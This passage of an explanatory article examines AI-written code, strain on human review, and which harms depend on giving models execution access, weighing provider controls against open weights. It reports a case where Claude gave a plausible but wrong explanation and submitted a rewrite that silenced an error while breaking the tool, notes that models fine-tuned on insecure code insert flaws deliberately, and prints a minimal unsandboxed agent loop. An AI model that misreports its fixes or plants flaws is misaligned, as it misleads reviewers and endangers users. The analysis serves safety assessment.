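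The revert rate is a poor measure of flaws that nobody has noticed. A log that accepts forged entries works normally until someone exploits it, perhaps years later. Less human review could lower the revert rate, because reviewers would find fewer mistakes to undo. Developers also fix many problems by adding a new change instead of reverting the old one. And if the number of changes triples while the share that are flawed stays the same, the number of flawed changes triples too. He and colleagues say they can't rule out harm to quality, since their measures miss security incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

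#### Can AI do the reviewing?

Automated review might make up for some of the lost human attention. In Spracklen and colleagues' tests, three of four models could tell their own invented packages from real ones more than 75% of the time, so a model can sometimes recognise its own mistakes. But nearly all models write the same insecure log entries, so a model used as a reviewer may not flag them.

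*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of how developers review code, found that 79% of respondents used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Only 13% to 23% let it write review comments on its own. The study found no evidence that using AI for review eliminates the difficulty of handling so much AI-written code.

Reviewing AI-written code can also take longer. At He and colleagues' company, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review than similar ones by the same author, but didn't need more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds.

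To spot a bad fix, a reviewer may need to know what caused the error. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a developer who got an error from Vendetect, the firm's tool for finding copied code. The developer asked Claude for help, and Claude blamed a complicated function and submitted a long rewrite. This removed the error, but the tool no longer produced any results. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capital letters, which the developer's computer treated as the same name.

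The reviewer had written the original function himself but still found Claude's explanation plausible at first. He discovered the mistake by running the program and its unit tests. If he had approved the change based on the explanation alone, it would have broken a working tool.

### Adding execution later

Anyone who controls the software around a model can add execution access. The core of a coding agent is only a few lines long:

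```
text = task
while True:
    reply = model(text)
    command = find_command(reply)
    if command is None:
        break
    text = text + reply + run(command)
```

Here `find_command` looks for a command in the model's reply, and `run` executes it and returns the output. A useful product needs much more, such as time limits and ways to shorten long text, but this loop is enough to give a model execution access. It has no sandbox, so the commands can do anything that the person who started the loop is allowed to do.

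The loop works just as well with a model that a company offers over the internet, although the company can monitor requests, refuse some and close accounts.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these controls. Santos de Moura and colleagues downloaded 20 open models, with 27 billion to 1.6 trillion weights, and ran each on a single machine with eight graphics processors. They asked the models only for code and ran it with other software. Returning the results to the model would have been enough to turn this setup into a simple agent. Not every open model would make a capable agent, but developers can't prevent users from trying to build one.

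#### From completion to agents

Between 2021 and 2026, coding products let models do more of the work of running code. In 2021, Copilot suggested lines as the user typed, and the user chose which to accept. In Perry and colleagues' 2022 experiment, participants could ask an assistant for whole functions but still had to copy and run the answers themselves.

The company that He and colleagues studied went through the later stages within about a year. Its records for Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, begin in February 2025, and those for the coding agent Claude Code begin that July. Claude Code soon became the main tool, and the company stopped using Cursor in February 2026. Agents that the company built appeared near the end of the study. Average monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

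Models that answer in a chat window are now often used as agents too. GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote insecure code in 13% of Santos de Moura and colleagues' tests, also powers OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Anyone making a safety case for a text-only version therefore has to assume that the developer could choose to give the model tools.

Late in the study by He and colleagues, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Code written by a model can enter a company's software this way without anyone reading it. Even if the model couldn't run code itself, the company's computers would eventually run what it wrote.

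### Which harms depend on execution access

Removing execution access affects the various harms very differently:

| Harm | Effect of removing execution access |
|---|---|
| A model damages files or attacks other computers during a task | largely prevented, unless a person carries out the steps |
| An attacker breaks into many organisations one by one | reduced, because people have to do the work for each target |
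| A user installs a harmful package under an invented name | delayed until the user types the command |
| An attacker distributes harmful software that victims install themselves | little affected |
| Working code contains a security flaw | unaffected |

The last row would be the same for a model that put flaws in its code on purpose, as the models fine-tuned on insecure code learned to do, because a person would still be the one who runs the program.

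For the package, the delay helps only if the user looks it up before installing it. Someone who installs every package a model suggests is about as exposed with a text-only model as with an agent that installs them itself. The protections in the first two rows are much stronger, but if a model's weights are public, they last only until someone connects it to a loop like the one above.
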